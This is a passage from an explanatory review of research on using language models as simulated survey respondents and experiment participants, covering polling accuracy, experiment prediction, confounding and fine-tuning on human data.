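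A test in Chile had better results on some questions. *Emulating Public Opinion* (González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas, 2025) compared almost 190,000 simulated profiles with a survey of a random sample of Chileans. The simulated answers were more than 90 percent accurate on questions about trust, but accuracy varied considerably between questions. The match was closest for people aged 45 to 59. Accuracy on the trust questions may be high partly because most people gave the same answer, which makes their answers easy to guess.

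*Performance and Biases of Large Language Models in Public Opinion Simulation* (Qu and Wang, 2024) compared countries directly, using ChatGPT and the World Values Survey. The simulation worked better for Western, English-speaking and developed countries, and especially well for the United States. All of these studies used models that are now old, and newer ones may have narrowed the gap. Still, a good score on American data is weak evidence that a simulation will work in a country like Indonesia. The best procedure may also differ from survey to survey. In Singapore, Lam and colleagues found that giving the model the whole questionnaire at once helped, but only under some conditions.

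### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

Verasight's most ambitious simulation of national opinion shows how much depends on the question. Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, set out to give the approach its best chance. (Their "twins" are composites, not copies of identified people.) They built the sample in four steps:

1. They drew 1,000 adult citizens from Census Bureau records, each with an age, sex, race, education, income and location.
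2. Statistical models fitted to about 15,000 Verasight interviews assigned each of them a party, an ideology, a 2024 vote, a view of their own finances and a main source of news.
3. GPT-5.4 received each profile and estimated the probability of every possible answer to 16 survey questions.
4. Morris and colleagues weighted the results to match known population totals, as pollsters do with real samples.

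The simulated percentage for each answer option differed from the percentage in Verasight's surveys by an average of 6.6 points, but the error varied sevenfold between questions.

| Question | Average error per option |
|---|---|
| Which party's candidate for Congress would you vote for? | 1.8 points |
| Do you approve of how Trump is handling his job? | 2.1 |
| Is the military operation in Iran a good use of tax money? | 4.6 |
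| Should the US adopt single-payer health care? | 6.5 |
| Should Washington, DC become a state? | 8.8 |
| Should the US deport all undocumented immigrants? | 9.2 |
| Would you consider a new party's candidate? | 10.1 |
| How should Congress trade off taxes, spending and the deficit? | 11.0 |
| How much have you heard about the US strike in Venezuela? | 12.8 |

The first two errors are close to what a real poll of 1,000 people would produce by chance. The Venezuela question has five options, so an average error of 12.8 points per option means that 32 percent of the simulated answers would have to change to match the human distribution. For the vote for Congress, which has three options, under 3 percent would have to change.

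Morris and colleagues explain the pattern mainly by whether party and ideology predict the answer. The questions on Iran and Venezuela support this. Both concern recent military action, but the Iran question asks for a judgment that follows party lines, while the Venezuela question asks how closely people have followed the news. The deportation question fits less well, because it divides the parties sharply but still had an error of 9.2 points. It specifies deportation regardless of criminal record or length of residence, and perhaps the model gave that condition too little weight.

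The 15,000 interviews, which Morris and colleagues value at $65,000 to $70,000, supplied both the attitudes in the profiles and the human percentages for the comparison, although GPT-5.4 was not given the answers it had to predict. *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* (Morris and Leff, 2026) reports much larger errors outside politics and with simpler personas. Morris and Leff invited pollsters and market researchers to submit questions and put them to 2,000 American adults. GPT-5.2 then answered as each of these people, given their demographic traits, politics and 2024 vote. Across 305 answer options to 52 questions, the average error was 14.5 points. With about six options per question, the average option drew 17 percent of respondents, so the average error was nearly as large as the average percentage. On the average question, about 43 percent of the simulated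 answers would have to change to match the human percentages.

Average error was lowest for politics (12.1 points) and highest for health care (23.4). The simulation did well on whether restricting Black Lives Matter protests is acceptable (2.5 points) and whether people would like to visit a hypothetical "Trump Land" theme park (3.8). The theme park question had not been polled heavily, so the simulation can do well on an unfamiliar question if people's politics predict their answers. It did badly on whether employers respect online degrees (33 points) and whether respondents had received inadequate medical care (30). Nothing in a persona such as a 39-year-old moderate Republican in Florida shows whether that person has had a bad experience with a doctor.

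A model could still match the overall survey result on such a question if it knew how common bad medical care is and spread its answers accordingly. But GPT-5.2 gave a single answer per persona, which tends to exaggerate the share of the more common answer. Morris and colleagues reduced this problem by asking GPT-5.4 for probabilities. But the two tests used different questions and models, so the drop from 14.5 to 6.6 points doesn't measure how much the change of method helped.

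Morris and Leff left questions that allow several answers out of the average because the results were so poor. One asked which animals respondents could beat in an unarmed fight, with options including a rat, a gorilla and a velociraptor. On these questions, GPT-5.2 usually picked one or two options and sometimes combined a real option with "none of the above". It never chose 24 of the 77 options, including one that 40 percent of the human respondents selected. Models also have trouble reproducing "don't know" answers. In Verasight's first test, GPT-4o-mini almost never gave that answer to an unfamiliar question about zoning rules, and it also misidentified the more popular side.

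Companies that sell simulated samples report better results. StatSocial, which builds its simulated respondents from data on people's observed behavior, claims in *How Accurate Are AI Surveys?* an average error of 3.3 points against published results from Pew, Gallup and Nielsen. It puts the error of ordinary online panels, whose members sign up themselves, at 5 to 6 points. This may well be true of the questions StatSocial tested, but a model may have seen published results in training, and the average error depends on the choice of questions. Morris and colleagues could have reported an error of 2 points if they had asked only about Trump and the vote for Congress. A more convincing test would use unpublished questions on varied topics, chosen by someone other than the seller.

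Adding simulated respondents doesn't reduce the error much. When Morris and colleagues increased their sample from 500 to 5,000, the average error fell from 6.8 to 6.7 points. In a real poll, a larger random sample reduces the error due to chance, and with 5,000 people the usual margin of error is about 1.4 points. Reporting that margin for a simulated sample would be badly misleading, because the formula assumes that the only error comes from which people happened to be sampled, while simulated answers also contain the model's mistakes, which remain when the sample grows.

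### Which groups come out wrong

A simulation can match the national figure even when it is wrong about every group. Suppose 5 percent of Democrats and 85 percent of Republicans approve of a president, and the parties are equally large. If the simulation gives 19 and 71 percent, it is off by 14 points for each party, but its total, 45 percent, is correct. Something similar happened in the test with GPT-5.4. The average error was 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents, but 6.6 for the whole population, because the simulation pulled both parties toward an even split.

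The language model may not be the only cause. Morris and colleagues predicted party, ideology and past vote with separate statistical models, which could easily have produced too many liberal Republicans and conservative Democrats. One profile they published describes a "very liberal" independent who didn't vote in 2024. Such people exist, but if a sample contains too many unusual combinations, the parties will look more alike than they are.

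Compared with a CNN poll of voters, the Senate simulation also understated the differences between groups, though it got the direction of most of them right. The simulated and polled figures had a correlation of 0.79. The errors were largest for young voters, independents and people who hadn't voted in 2024. These people have weaker ties to a party or a shorter voting record, so a persona contains less information to predict their choice. Independents were also a problem for Argyle and colleagues' much older model.

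By contrast, Smith and colleagues (2026) at Pew report in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal. The accompanying *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, published in September 2026, concludes that simulated surveys are a poor guide to public opinion and make particularly large errors for certain groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Whether a simulation exaggerates or understates differences probably depends on how researchers build the personas and collect the answers.

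Pew, like Verasight, surveys real people. Two days before the study appeared, Deane (2026) wrote in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* that Pew doesn't use AI to create or model public opinion. Pew's finding about Black adults agrees with Verasight's first test, in which the error averaged roughly 15 points for Black and Hispanic respondents but was only about four for Trump's overall approval.

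Simulation would be most useful for people whom pollsters struggle to reach, since only about 0.5 to 2 percent of Americans now complete an interview when a pollster calls or texts. But Kennedy and colleagues found that the models they tested did substantially worse on less common groups, such as Black Republicans. Race and party point to different answers for such a group, and a real survey may include too few members to check the simulated answers.

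## Can simulated participants reproduce psychology and economics experiments?

Language models often predict which way an experiment will turn out, and they are fairly good at telling strong effects from weak ones. But they tend to overestimate the size of effects, and in some very simple games they behave very differently from people.

An experiment is in one respect easier to simulate than an opinion poll, because only the difference between groups has to be right. Suppose 40 percent of people support a policy, and 45 percent do after reading an argument for it. A simulation that gives 55 and 60 percent would be a bad poll because it overestimates support by 15 points in both groups, but it gets the argument's 5-point effect right.

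### From personas to an effect

In a typical experiment, researchers randomly assign each participant to one condition, such as reading an article with or without a certain argument, and then ask everyone the same question. The simulated version has four steps:

1. Write persona prompts for a sample of participants.
2. Add the material from one condition to each prompt.
3. Ask the question and record the answer.
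4. Subtract the average answer in the control condition from the average in the treatment condition.

With T for treatment and C for control, the estimated effect is

$$\hat\tau = \bar y_T - \bar y_C$$

The personas may be demographic sketches or digital twins, like those Peng and colleagues tested in 19 studies. Unlike a human, a simulated participant can go through every condition in separate sessions without remembering the others. Each condition then has the same personas, which removes chance differences between the groups.

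The snow shovel study by Horton and colleagues had this form, with the new price as the condition. Around the same time, *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher and colleagues, 2022) proposed "Turing experiments", in which a model has to reproduce how a whole sample of people behaves, rather than pass for one person as in Alan Turing's test. One experiment used sentences such as "The old man the boat", which readers tend to misread at first because "man" is the verb. Another simulated Stanley Milgram's study of obedience, in which an experimenter orders participants to give someone electric shocks. Milgram's study is probably in the models' training data, so Aher and colleagues also invented their own obedience scenario, as well as new sentences and general-knowledge questions.

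The general-knowledge questions tested the wisdom of crowds, the tendency of many people's guesses to average out close to the truth. Larger models reproduced this no better than smaller ones, and if anything did worse, because they have learned more facts that they must leave out when simulating someone who doesn't know them. Some produced simulated people who gave the exact right answer to questions that real people can only guess at.

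### The *Nature* study

The strongest evidence for simulated experiments comes from *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, which Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues published in *Nature* in July 2026. They collected 70 survey experiments with nationally representative samples of Americans, totaling 119,330 participants. The original researchers had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only the results that worked. Ashokkumar's team had GPT-4 simulate how a representative sample would respond to each condition, then compared the resulting 469 effects with the human ones.

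*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, used a slightly different archive of 476 effects and 105,165 participants. It reports a strong correlation of 0.85 between predicted and real effects, so the predictions account for about 72 percent of the variation in the real effects (0.85²).

Memorized results are unlikely to explain the correlation. Many of the studies came out after GPT-4's training data ended, and the correlation stayed high for those that nobody had published or posted by then, at 0.90 in the working paper. A new study can still test an old idea, though, and the model may do well because it has read about similar experiments. That is a legitimate way to forecast, but it gives less reason to trust the model on a truly new question.

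Ashokkumar and colleagues also compared GPT-4 with people who forecast the results. The model was about as accurate as the people's pooled forecasts, which are hard to match because pooling cancels out many individual mistakes. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, points out in a commentary that combining the model's predictions with the human ones worked better than either alone, so the two must make somewhat different errors.

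Correlations were lower for 15 megastudies with 606 effects than for the main archive, though they were again comparable to those of pooled forecasts, this time from experts. A megastudy tests many interventions on the same outcome, such as 20 messages that all encourage vaccination. These interventions often have similar effects, which makes them harder to rank and may partly explain the lower correlations. For example, if the predictions contained as much random error as before but the real effects varied only a third as much, a correlation of 0.85 would fall to about 0.47. The lower correlations matter because many users would want to use a simulation to choose among similar messages.

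Ashokkumar and colleagues asked 460 social scientists how they would probably use such predictions and what risks they saw. They then used their archives to assess several uses: running a pilot test, choosing which interventions to try, and spotting published effects that need replication. They also examined two risks, bias and misuse. GPT-4 did broadly well across demographic groups but was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples. Pew found especially large errors for Republicans when models simulated opinions, so a model that accurately predicts how a message changes a group's views may not accurately predict the views themselves. To study misuse, Ashokkumar's team tested whether GPT-4 could pick out the social media posts most likely to put people off COVID vaccination. As Bickley notes, a model that refuses to write such posts may still help someone choose among existing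 ones.

The evidence covers text-based survey experiments on Americans. In these experiments, GPT-4 achieved high correlations, and so did prominent open-weight models, which anyone can download. But a cheaper model may not do as well, and the team's public demonstration uses a smaller one, GPT-4o-mini, to save money.

### When it matters that effects are too large

GPT-4's effects were around twice as large as the real ones, according to Bickley. This is compatible with a high correlation, because correlation ignores scale. Here is an invented example with four messages that encourage vaccination:

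| Message | Real effect | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 point | 2 points |
| B | 2 points | 4 points |
| C | 3 points | 6 points |
| D | 4 points | 8 points |

The correlation is a perfect 1, and every prediction is wrong by 100 percent.

A health department that has already decided to send one message can use these predictions to choose it, since D is the best choice either way. But the predictions can mislead a department that is still deciding whether to run the campaign at all. If sending message D to 10,000 people costs $100,000, the simulation predicts 800 extra vaccinations at $125 each, but the department would actually get 400 at $250 each. A department willing to pay up to $200 per extra vaccination would then fund a campaign that it should reject.

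The error matters even more when planning a human study, because the number of participants needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. If an outcome is measured on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 20, a researcher needs about 390 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 4 points. If the true effect is 2 points, the study needs about 1,570 per group, and with only 390 the chance of detecting it is about 29 percent. A researcher who uses a simulation as a pilot, one of the most natural uses, may therefore recruit only a quarter of the participants the study needs.

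Halving every prediction would correct the example, but might not correct a real set of predictions, in which some effects may be three times too large and others about right. If predictions are inflated more for some types of intervention than for others, the interventions can also end up in the wrong order. Researchers can use human data to estimate a correction. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* goes further, calling it unreliable to replace participants and using the model's predictions as auxiliary data in experiments with real people.

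### Replications of published findings

Another approach is to rerun published experiments on simulated participants and count how many findings reappear. Cui and colleagues did this with GPT-4 for 154 psychology experiments. According to *The AI interviewer*, the model reproduced 76 percent of main effects but only 47 percent of interactions, and it distorted the sizes of effects. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas* (2024) reports similar results for 133 findings from media research. Its simulated participants reproduced 84 of 111 main effects (76 percent) but only 6 of 22 interactions (27 percent). An effect counted as reproduced if it had the right direction and level of statistical significance.

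A main effect is a difference between conditions, such as higher sales with an advertisement than without it. An interaction is a difference between two such differences, such as the advertisement increasing sales more among young people than among old people. To reproduce an interaction, a simulation has to predict how each group responds, which is harder than predicting how people respond on average.

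The original interactions may also be less trustworthy. If a study splits its participants into two equal groups to compare the effect in each, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of the main effect. An interaction half as large as the main effect therefore needs 16 times as many participants to be detected as reliably. Few studies have that many, so published interactions are more likely than main effects to be flukes, and human replications often fail to find them too. Some of the simulations' failures may therefore reflect errors in the original studies. But someone who wants to know which customers an advertisement will persuade still can't rely on a tool that reproduces only a quarter to a half of published interactions.

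Cui and colleagues also found that GPT-4 often produced significant results where the original study had found none. This is partly because a small effect can become significant when answers vary less or samples are larger. Suppose a treatment shifts answers by 0.1 human standard deviations, and each group has 100 participants. The standard error is 0.14, so the shift is far from significant. If simulated answers vary only 30 percent as much as human ones, the standard error falls to 0.04, and the same shift becomes significant. Simulating 1,000 participants per group would have a similar effect, at little cost. In an extreme case from 2026, three leading models gave identical answers within each condition of one study, so any difference between conditions would look certain.

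A simulation that finds a significant effect where the human study didn't isn't always wrong, since the human study may have been too small to detect a real effect. But statistical significance in a simulation is almost uninformative, because it depends on how many participants the researcher chose to simulate and how much the model's answers vary, neither of which has much to do with people.

### The 11–20 money request game

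Most of these tests measure whether a model reproduces the difference between conditions. *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Burtch and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) examines the choices themselves in a simple two-player game. Each player requests between 11 and 20 shekels and receives that amount. A player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other receives 20 more.

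Asking for 20 is safe. But if the other player asks for 20, asking for 19 earns 39. If the other player has thought of that and asks for 19, the best request is 18, and so on. Researchers use the game to measure how many steps ahead people think. Someone who asks for 20 has taken no steps, and someone who asks for 17 has taken three. Among the 108 people in the original experiment, the typical choice was 17.

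Perfectly rational players wouldn't all choose the same number. Asking for 20 always pays 20. Asking for 19 pays 19 plus a chance of the bonus, so it is worth the same only if the other player asks for 20 with a probability of 5 percent. Continuing in this way gives the equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing strategy:

| Request | 20 | 19 | 18 | 17 | 16 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
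| Probability | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 25% |

In early 2024, Gao and colleagues had eight models play 1,000 separate sessions each. Every model's distribution of answers differed significantly from the human one. The advanced models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, mostly asked for 20 or 19. This matches neither human play nor the equilibrium, so the problem wasn't that the models were too rational. The older GPT-3.5 gave answers that varied more than people's.

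The models also didn't respond to a rule change the way people do. In one variant, a player who asks for 20 also earns the bonus if the other asks for 11, which makes 20 more attractive as a starting point. People then choose 19 more often. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus didn't change their answers, and GPT-3.5 moved toward 12. So the models failed to predict the difference between conditions in this game, though they predicted such differences well in the *Nature* study.

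The models' answers changed with details that shouldn't matter. GPT-4's choices reflected fewer steps of thinking ahead in Chinese than in English, and GPT-3.5's answers varied less when the prompt told it to act as a rational or a human player. Asking for step-by-step reasoning mostly didn't bring the models closer to people, and giving them examples of human choices helped only slightly. Centaur, a model trained on many other psychology experiments, also failed to match people. Only a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on the human results matched them, and Gao and colleagues think it merely imitated those results.

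Memorization may explain why models looked better in earlier studies. They could recite the rules of classic games that measure the same kind of reasoning, such as the beauty contest (in which players try to guess a fraction of the average guess), but not the rules of the less famous 11–20 game. Some also seemed to misunderstand the rules when asked to explain their choices.

These models are now more than two years old. Current ones surely understand the game, but they may still not play it as people do. The human pattern arises because people stop thinking at different points, and better reasoning doesn't enable a model to predict where each of them will stop. In *BehaviorBench*, the 2026 benchmark that includes economic games, even the best model was still several times further from the human results than a new human sample would be.

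### Changing the price changes the scene

Gui and Toubia (2023) argue in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* that changing the experimental condition in a prompt can also change the simulated participant, however accurately the model represents people. In a real experiment, random assignment works because participants' incomes, habits and surroundings exist before the researcher assigns them to a condition, so these are the same on average in every group. A simulated participant has only the traits given in the prompt, and the model fills in the rest from a prompt that also contains the condition.

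Suppose a researcher wants to know how many people will buy a bottle of cola at $2 and at $4. The prompt gives the price but not the place. The model may take a $2 bottle to be in a supermarket and a $4 bottle to be in a stadium, where thirsty people have little choice. Say it would predict these purchase rates if it knew the place:

| Price | Supermarket | Stadium |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | 60% | 80% |
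| $4 | 20% | 50% |

If the model treats the $2 bottle as 90 percent likely to be in a supermarket, the simulated rate is 62 percent (0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 80). If it treats the $4 bottle as 90 percent likely to be in a stadium, the rate is 47 percent (0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 50). Doubling the price therefore seems to lower sales by 15 percentage points. The real drop is 40 points in a supermarket and 30 in a stadium, so the estimate is wrong for both places even though every number in the table is right.

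With Y for the purchase, p for the price and U for everything the prompt leaves out, the researcher wants

$$E[Y(p_2, U)] - E[Y(p_1, U)]$$

with the same U on both sides, but the simulation gives

$$E[Y(p_2, U) \mid p_2] - E[Y(p_1, U) \mid p_1]$$

where U changes with the price. Economists call this confounding. Simulating more participants doesn't help, because all of them have the same problem. Gui and Toubia compared simulations with an actual experiment on 40 products and found that confounding can lead to implausible results.

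Researchers can add the missing details to the prompt, such as the store, the usual price and the prices of competing brands, but they can't list everything. Gui and Toubia also point out that the model gives more weight to details mentioned in the prompt. A real shopper may barely notice the price of the next brand, but a simulated shopper is likely to take it into account if the prompt includes it, so the simulation represents an unusually attentive customer.

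Gui and Toubia recommend telling the model about the design of the experiment, for instance that the researcher is randomly varying the price and nothing else. This made the simulations more accurate for every model they tested, including models that reason before they answer. In human research, experimenters usually hide the design because participants who know it may behave differently. A model that is told what the researcher is varying might likewise exaggerate its importance. The evidence also covers only purchase decisions, and the improved estimates of demand may still be too inaccurate for setting prices.

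The objection is probably weaker for the messages in many survey experiments, since a paragraph about vaccines gives few clues about who is reading it or where. But a prompt in which someone reads an article from a religious magazine may still lead the model to simulate a religious reader.

### Differences between tasks and models

Some researchers ask a model to forecast an experiment's result directly instead of simulating the participants. In *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4's forecasts for a large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions had a correlation of 0.89 with the real effects, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts. The correlation for GPT-3.5, the previous generation of the model, was only 0.07.

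A model's direct forecast of an experiment's result can differ from the result it produces by simulating the participants. In *Automated social science*, simulated bidders in an auction produced prices close to what economic theory predicts, but the model's direct forecasts of those prices were inaccurate. In the other scenarios, the model could predict the direction of the simulated effects but could not reliably predict their size.

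Accuracy also depends on the subject of the experiment. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) used a model to predict the outcomes of 276 experiments that economists had run in everyday settings, and 78 percent of the predictions were correct. The results were very uneven, and the model had particular trouble with ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) tested 11 models on nine experiments about business operations. The Qwen model with 72 billion parameters reproduced seven of the nine results, and the one with 7 billion reproduced three. Nearly all the models failed on at least one experiment, most often one on how waiting times affect purchases. People dislike waiting, but a long line can also suggest that the product is worth having, so a model has to predict which effect will be stronger.

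*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (2026) shows the same unevenness. It gave GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans pairs of life stories that differed in things like income, lifespan and working conditions, and asked which life they would prefer. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. A model can achieve this by always picking the more popular life, because it will then agree with people more often than they agree with one another. The more useful finding is that GPT-5.4 and people placed similar average values on several features of a life, since economists want these averages from a study like this.

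Results for moral judgments were less encouraging. In *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025; latest version October 2026) slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier research. The models' ratings matched human ratings significantly less well on the new versions, and the size of the drop varied by model. Schröder and colleagues therefore advise researchers to compare simulated and human answers for the specific experiment they want to run. This is sound advice, but following it requires human participants, which gives up much of the saving from simulating them. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) instead trained models on the results of 210 past experiments, hoping that what the models learned would carry over to new ones.

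## Does better prompting or training on human data improve simulators?

Training a language model on people's answers makes its answer distributions much more realistic, and a better prompt sometimes does too. Predictions for individuals improve less. When researchers already have human answers to the question they care about, an ordinary statistical model may still do better than a language model.

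### What a better prompt can do

A longer backstory helps only if the details bear on the question. In their Taiwanese survey, Ku and colleagues found that five background facts barely helped predict people's answers. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, was 47.0 percent accurate using these facts, compared with 46.6 percent for always choosing the most common answer. When language models also received a person's answers to 28 other questions, the best of them reached 52.1 percent. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached 58.3 percent with the same information.

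The forest was trained on about 960 other respondents' answers to the target questions, which is a big advantage. But the language models were also helped by prompts that included the population's answer distributions. The two best language models did preserve more of the variety in people's answers, with about 85 percent of the human standard deviation compared with the forest's 72 percent.

The forest's lead over the language models was largest on a scale from Taiwanese independence (0) to unification with China (10), where it was right 56 percent of the time and they averaged 23 percent. Because post-training makes models cautious about sensitive topics, Ku and colleagues also tested versions without the tendency to refuse requests. Overall accuracy stayed the same for one model and fell by about two points for another and about six for a third, so excessive caution doesn't seem to be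 the main problem.

For population totals, the backstories may not need to describe real people. In *Random Silicon Sampling*, Sun, Lee and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 to simulate the 2020 US presidential vote. They drew each persona's eight traits, including party and ideology, independently of one another in proportion to the survey's totals, so a persona could easily be a conservative Democrat. In ten runs, Joe Biden received 56.6 to 58.0 percent of the simulated vote, compared with 58.9 percent among the survey's participants. Personas copied from the participants did slightly worse, at 55.6 percent. The random personas did much worse on other topics, especially for Black respondents and independents, so the close match on the vote is weak evidence that they were realistic.

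Adding a single relevant fact to a prompt can make a simulation much more accurate. In a simulation of the European Social Survey described in *Answering the persona, not the person*, naming the respondent's country raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52. A correlation near zero is expected when the country is omitted, because the model then has little information to distinguish countries. With the country named, the model reproduced some of the real national differences, though its accuracy varied substantially between questions.

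### From free text to a rating

Changing how the model answers can help more than changing the persona. A model that has to give a number on a rating scale often picks a safe one in the middle. Semantic similarity rating lets it reply in words and then converts the words into ratings. Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, tested the method on 57 surveys about ideas for personal care products, with 9,300 American respondents. The procedure has five steps:

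1. The model receives a persona and a picture describing the product.
2. It writes a short reply to the question of how likely it is to buy the product.
3. A separate program, called an embedding model, turns the reply into a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
4. The program does the same with five reference statements, one for each rating from "very unlikely to buy" to "very likely".
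5. The researcher calculates how similar the reply is to each statement, subtracts the lowest similarity from all five, and rescales the results to sum to one.

With $s_r$ for the similarity to the statement for rating r, the probability of that rating is

$$p(r) = \frac{s_r - s_{\min}}{\sum_{k=1}^{5} (s_k - s_{\min})}$$

Suppose the similarities are 0.50, 0.52, 0.56, 0.62 and 0.60. The reply then counts as 0 percent a rating of 1, 7 percent a 2, 20 percent a 3, 40 percent a 4 and 33 percent a 5. Maier and colleagues averaged the results over six sets of reference statements.

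When GPT-4o gave ratings directly, it usually answered 3, while most people answered 4 or 5. The match between distributions was 0.26 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Semantic similarity rating, which converts written replies into ratings, raised it to 0.88, but some of this improvement comes from the conversion, which turns even one definite reply into a spread of ratings. Gemini 2.0 Flash matched the distributions better without demographic details than with them, at 0.91, but became much worse at telling popular products from unpopular ones.

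The study's best-known result is that the method achieves 90 percent of human test–retest reliability. This figure is a ratio of two correlations, not the share of answers that were right. Maier and colleagues correlated the simulated and human average ratings of the 57 products, which gave 0.72 for GPT-4o in the full surveys. To find out how high such a correlation could be, they repeatedly split each survey's respondents into two random halves and correlated the halves' averages. The 90 percent is the simulation's correlation with one half, divided by the correlation between the halves.

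This ceiling is too low, because both halves contain sampling error, while a simulation may contain very little. If the two halves had a correlation of 0.64, a simulator that predicted each product's true average exactly would reach a correlation of 0.80 (the square root of 0.64) and score 125 percent. So 90 percent is a good result, but it doesn't mean the simulator is 90 percent as accurate as it could be.

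Maier and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with boosted decision trees trained on half of the surveys. The trees scored 65 percent on the other half, compared with 88 percent for GPT-4o. The trees had only the respondents' demographics and the product's category, price tier and source, while GPT-4o had the full description. A fairer comparison would give the trees the description too.

The researchers work for Colgate-Palmolive and PyMC Labs, a consulting firm, and both companies could profit from cheaper consumer research. They published the code. They acknowledge that they adjusted the reference statements by hand to suit these 57 surveys, so the method may do worse on other surveys. They also expect it to fail for products that people rarely discuss online. The surveys measured what people said they would buy, which may differ from what they actually buy.

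### Training on survey answers

Prompting leaves the model itself unchanged. Fine-tuning continues its training on a smaller set of examples, in this case survey questions together with the answers of particular groups. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, assembled a dataset called SubPOP, which includes 3,229 training questions from Pew's American Trends Panel, with the answers of 22 groups such as Southerners and Democrats. In each training example, the model reads a group and a question and assigns a probability to each answer option. An algorithm then adjusts the model to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the human shares $p_k$ and the model's probabilities $q_k$:

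$$D = \sum_k p_k \ln \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

The divergence is 0 for a perfect match and grows quickly if the model assigns too little probability to an answer that many people give. When 60 percent of a group say "yes" and 40 percent say "no", predicting an even split gives a divergence of only 0.02, while predicting "yes" with 99 percent probability gives 1.18. If the model assigns "no" zero probability, the divergence is infinite. Training to minimize this divergence therefore directly counteracts flattening, unlike training that rewards only the most common answer.

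Suh and colleagues tested four models on Pew questions about other topics and on the General Social Survey. The table shows the average Wasserstein distance between the human answers and those of the largest model, Llama 3 70B.

| | Other Pew questions | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Even split among the options | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Best prompt | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Fine-tuned on SubPOP | 0.094 | 0.096 |
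| Another human sample | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Fine-tuning closed 41 percent of the gap between the best prompt and a human sample on the Pew questions, and 50 percent on the General Social Survey. Prompts that included five similar questions and their results did worse than the best prompt without them. Fine-tuning also made a smaller model respond to the group named in the prompt. Naming a group's level of education brought the predictions closer to that group's answers after training, but hardly did so before.

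The improvement may nevertheless have little to do with the group. In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of training to the World Values Survey, using 46 countries and 150 questions. On new countries and questions, the average similarity between Llama 3 8B's predictions and the human distributions rose from 0.613 to 0.823, where 1 is a perfect match. When they replaced the country in each prompt with a random one, the trained model still scored 0.786. So about four fifths of the improvement came from learning how people in general divide among the options, rather than from knowing the country.

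The trained models also predicted smaller differences between countries than the survey found. They generally beat a simple statistical method that looks up the most similar training examples, but Cao and colleagues advise against using language models to simulate survey distributions for now.

### Training on experiments

Kolluri and colleagues built SocSci210, a dataset of 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 experimental studies. They trained models on 170 of the studies and tested them on the other 40. Before training, Qwen2.5 14B was no closer to the human distributions than an even spread of answers, with a Wasserstein distance of 0.205 compared with 0.203. Training reduced the model's distance to 0.151, better than GPT-4o's 0.174. The practical limit was 0.125, the distance for resampled human answers.

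The same training lowered the model's accuracy at predicting individuals' answers from 72.9 to 69.5 percent. Kolluri and colleagues also trained the model to prefer a person's real answer to one from a different kind of person. This raised accuracy to 74.0 percent but reduced the distance only to 0.181. Researchers therefore have to decide before training whether they want realistic totals or the best guess for each person.

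*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduces Centaur, a more ambitious attempt to predict human behavior in psychology experiments. Centaur is Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on Psych-101, a collection of 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made more than 10 million choices. The researchers turned each participant's session into text, including the instructions and every choice, and trained the model to predict only the choices, not the instructions. They kept the original model fixed and trained a small set of added parameters equal to 0.15 percent of its size. Training took about five days on a single processor.

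Binz and colleagues measured how much probability Centaur gave to the choices people made. The table converts their results into a typical probability per choice (a geometric mean) for Centaur, Llama without fine-tuning, and specialized models from cognitive science.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialized models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
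| Gambling task with three options | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | – |

The new story replaced spaceships with magic carpets, and the three-option task differed only modestly from training tasks that had two options or more than three. Logical reasoning was really new to Centaur, and its advantage there was small. The questions came from the US law school admission test, which has five options per question. If the experiment kept that format, random guessing would give each participant's choice a probability of 20 percent, slightly more than Centaur did.

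In most of these tests, Centaur was given each participant's earlier choices when it predicted the next one. Binz and colleagues also had it play some tasks using its own earlier choices instead. In one gambling task, it earned an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored unfamiliar options about as much as they did. Independent results are more mixed. In *BehaviorBench*, Centaur did much better on distributions than on individuals, and it failed to match people in the 11–20 game. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) notes that Centaur explains from just under 10 percent to over 90 percent of the variation in human data, depending on the task.

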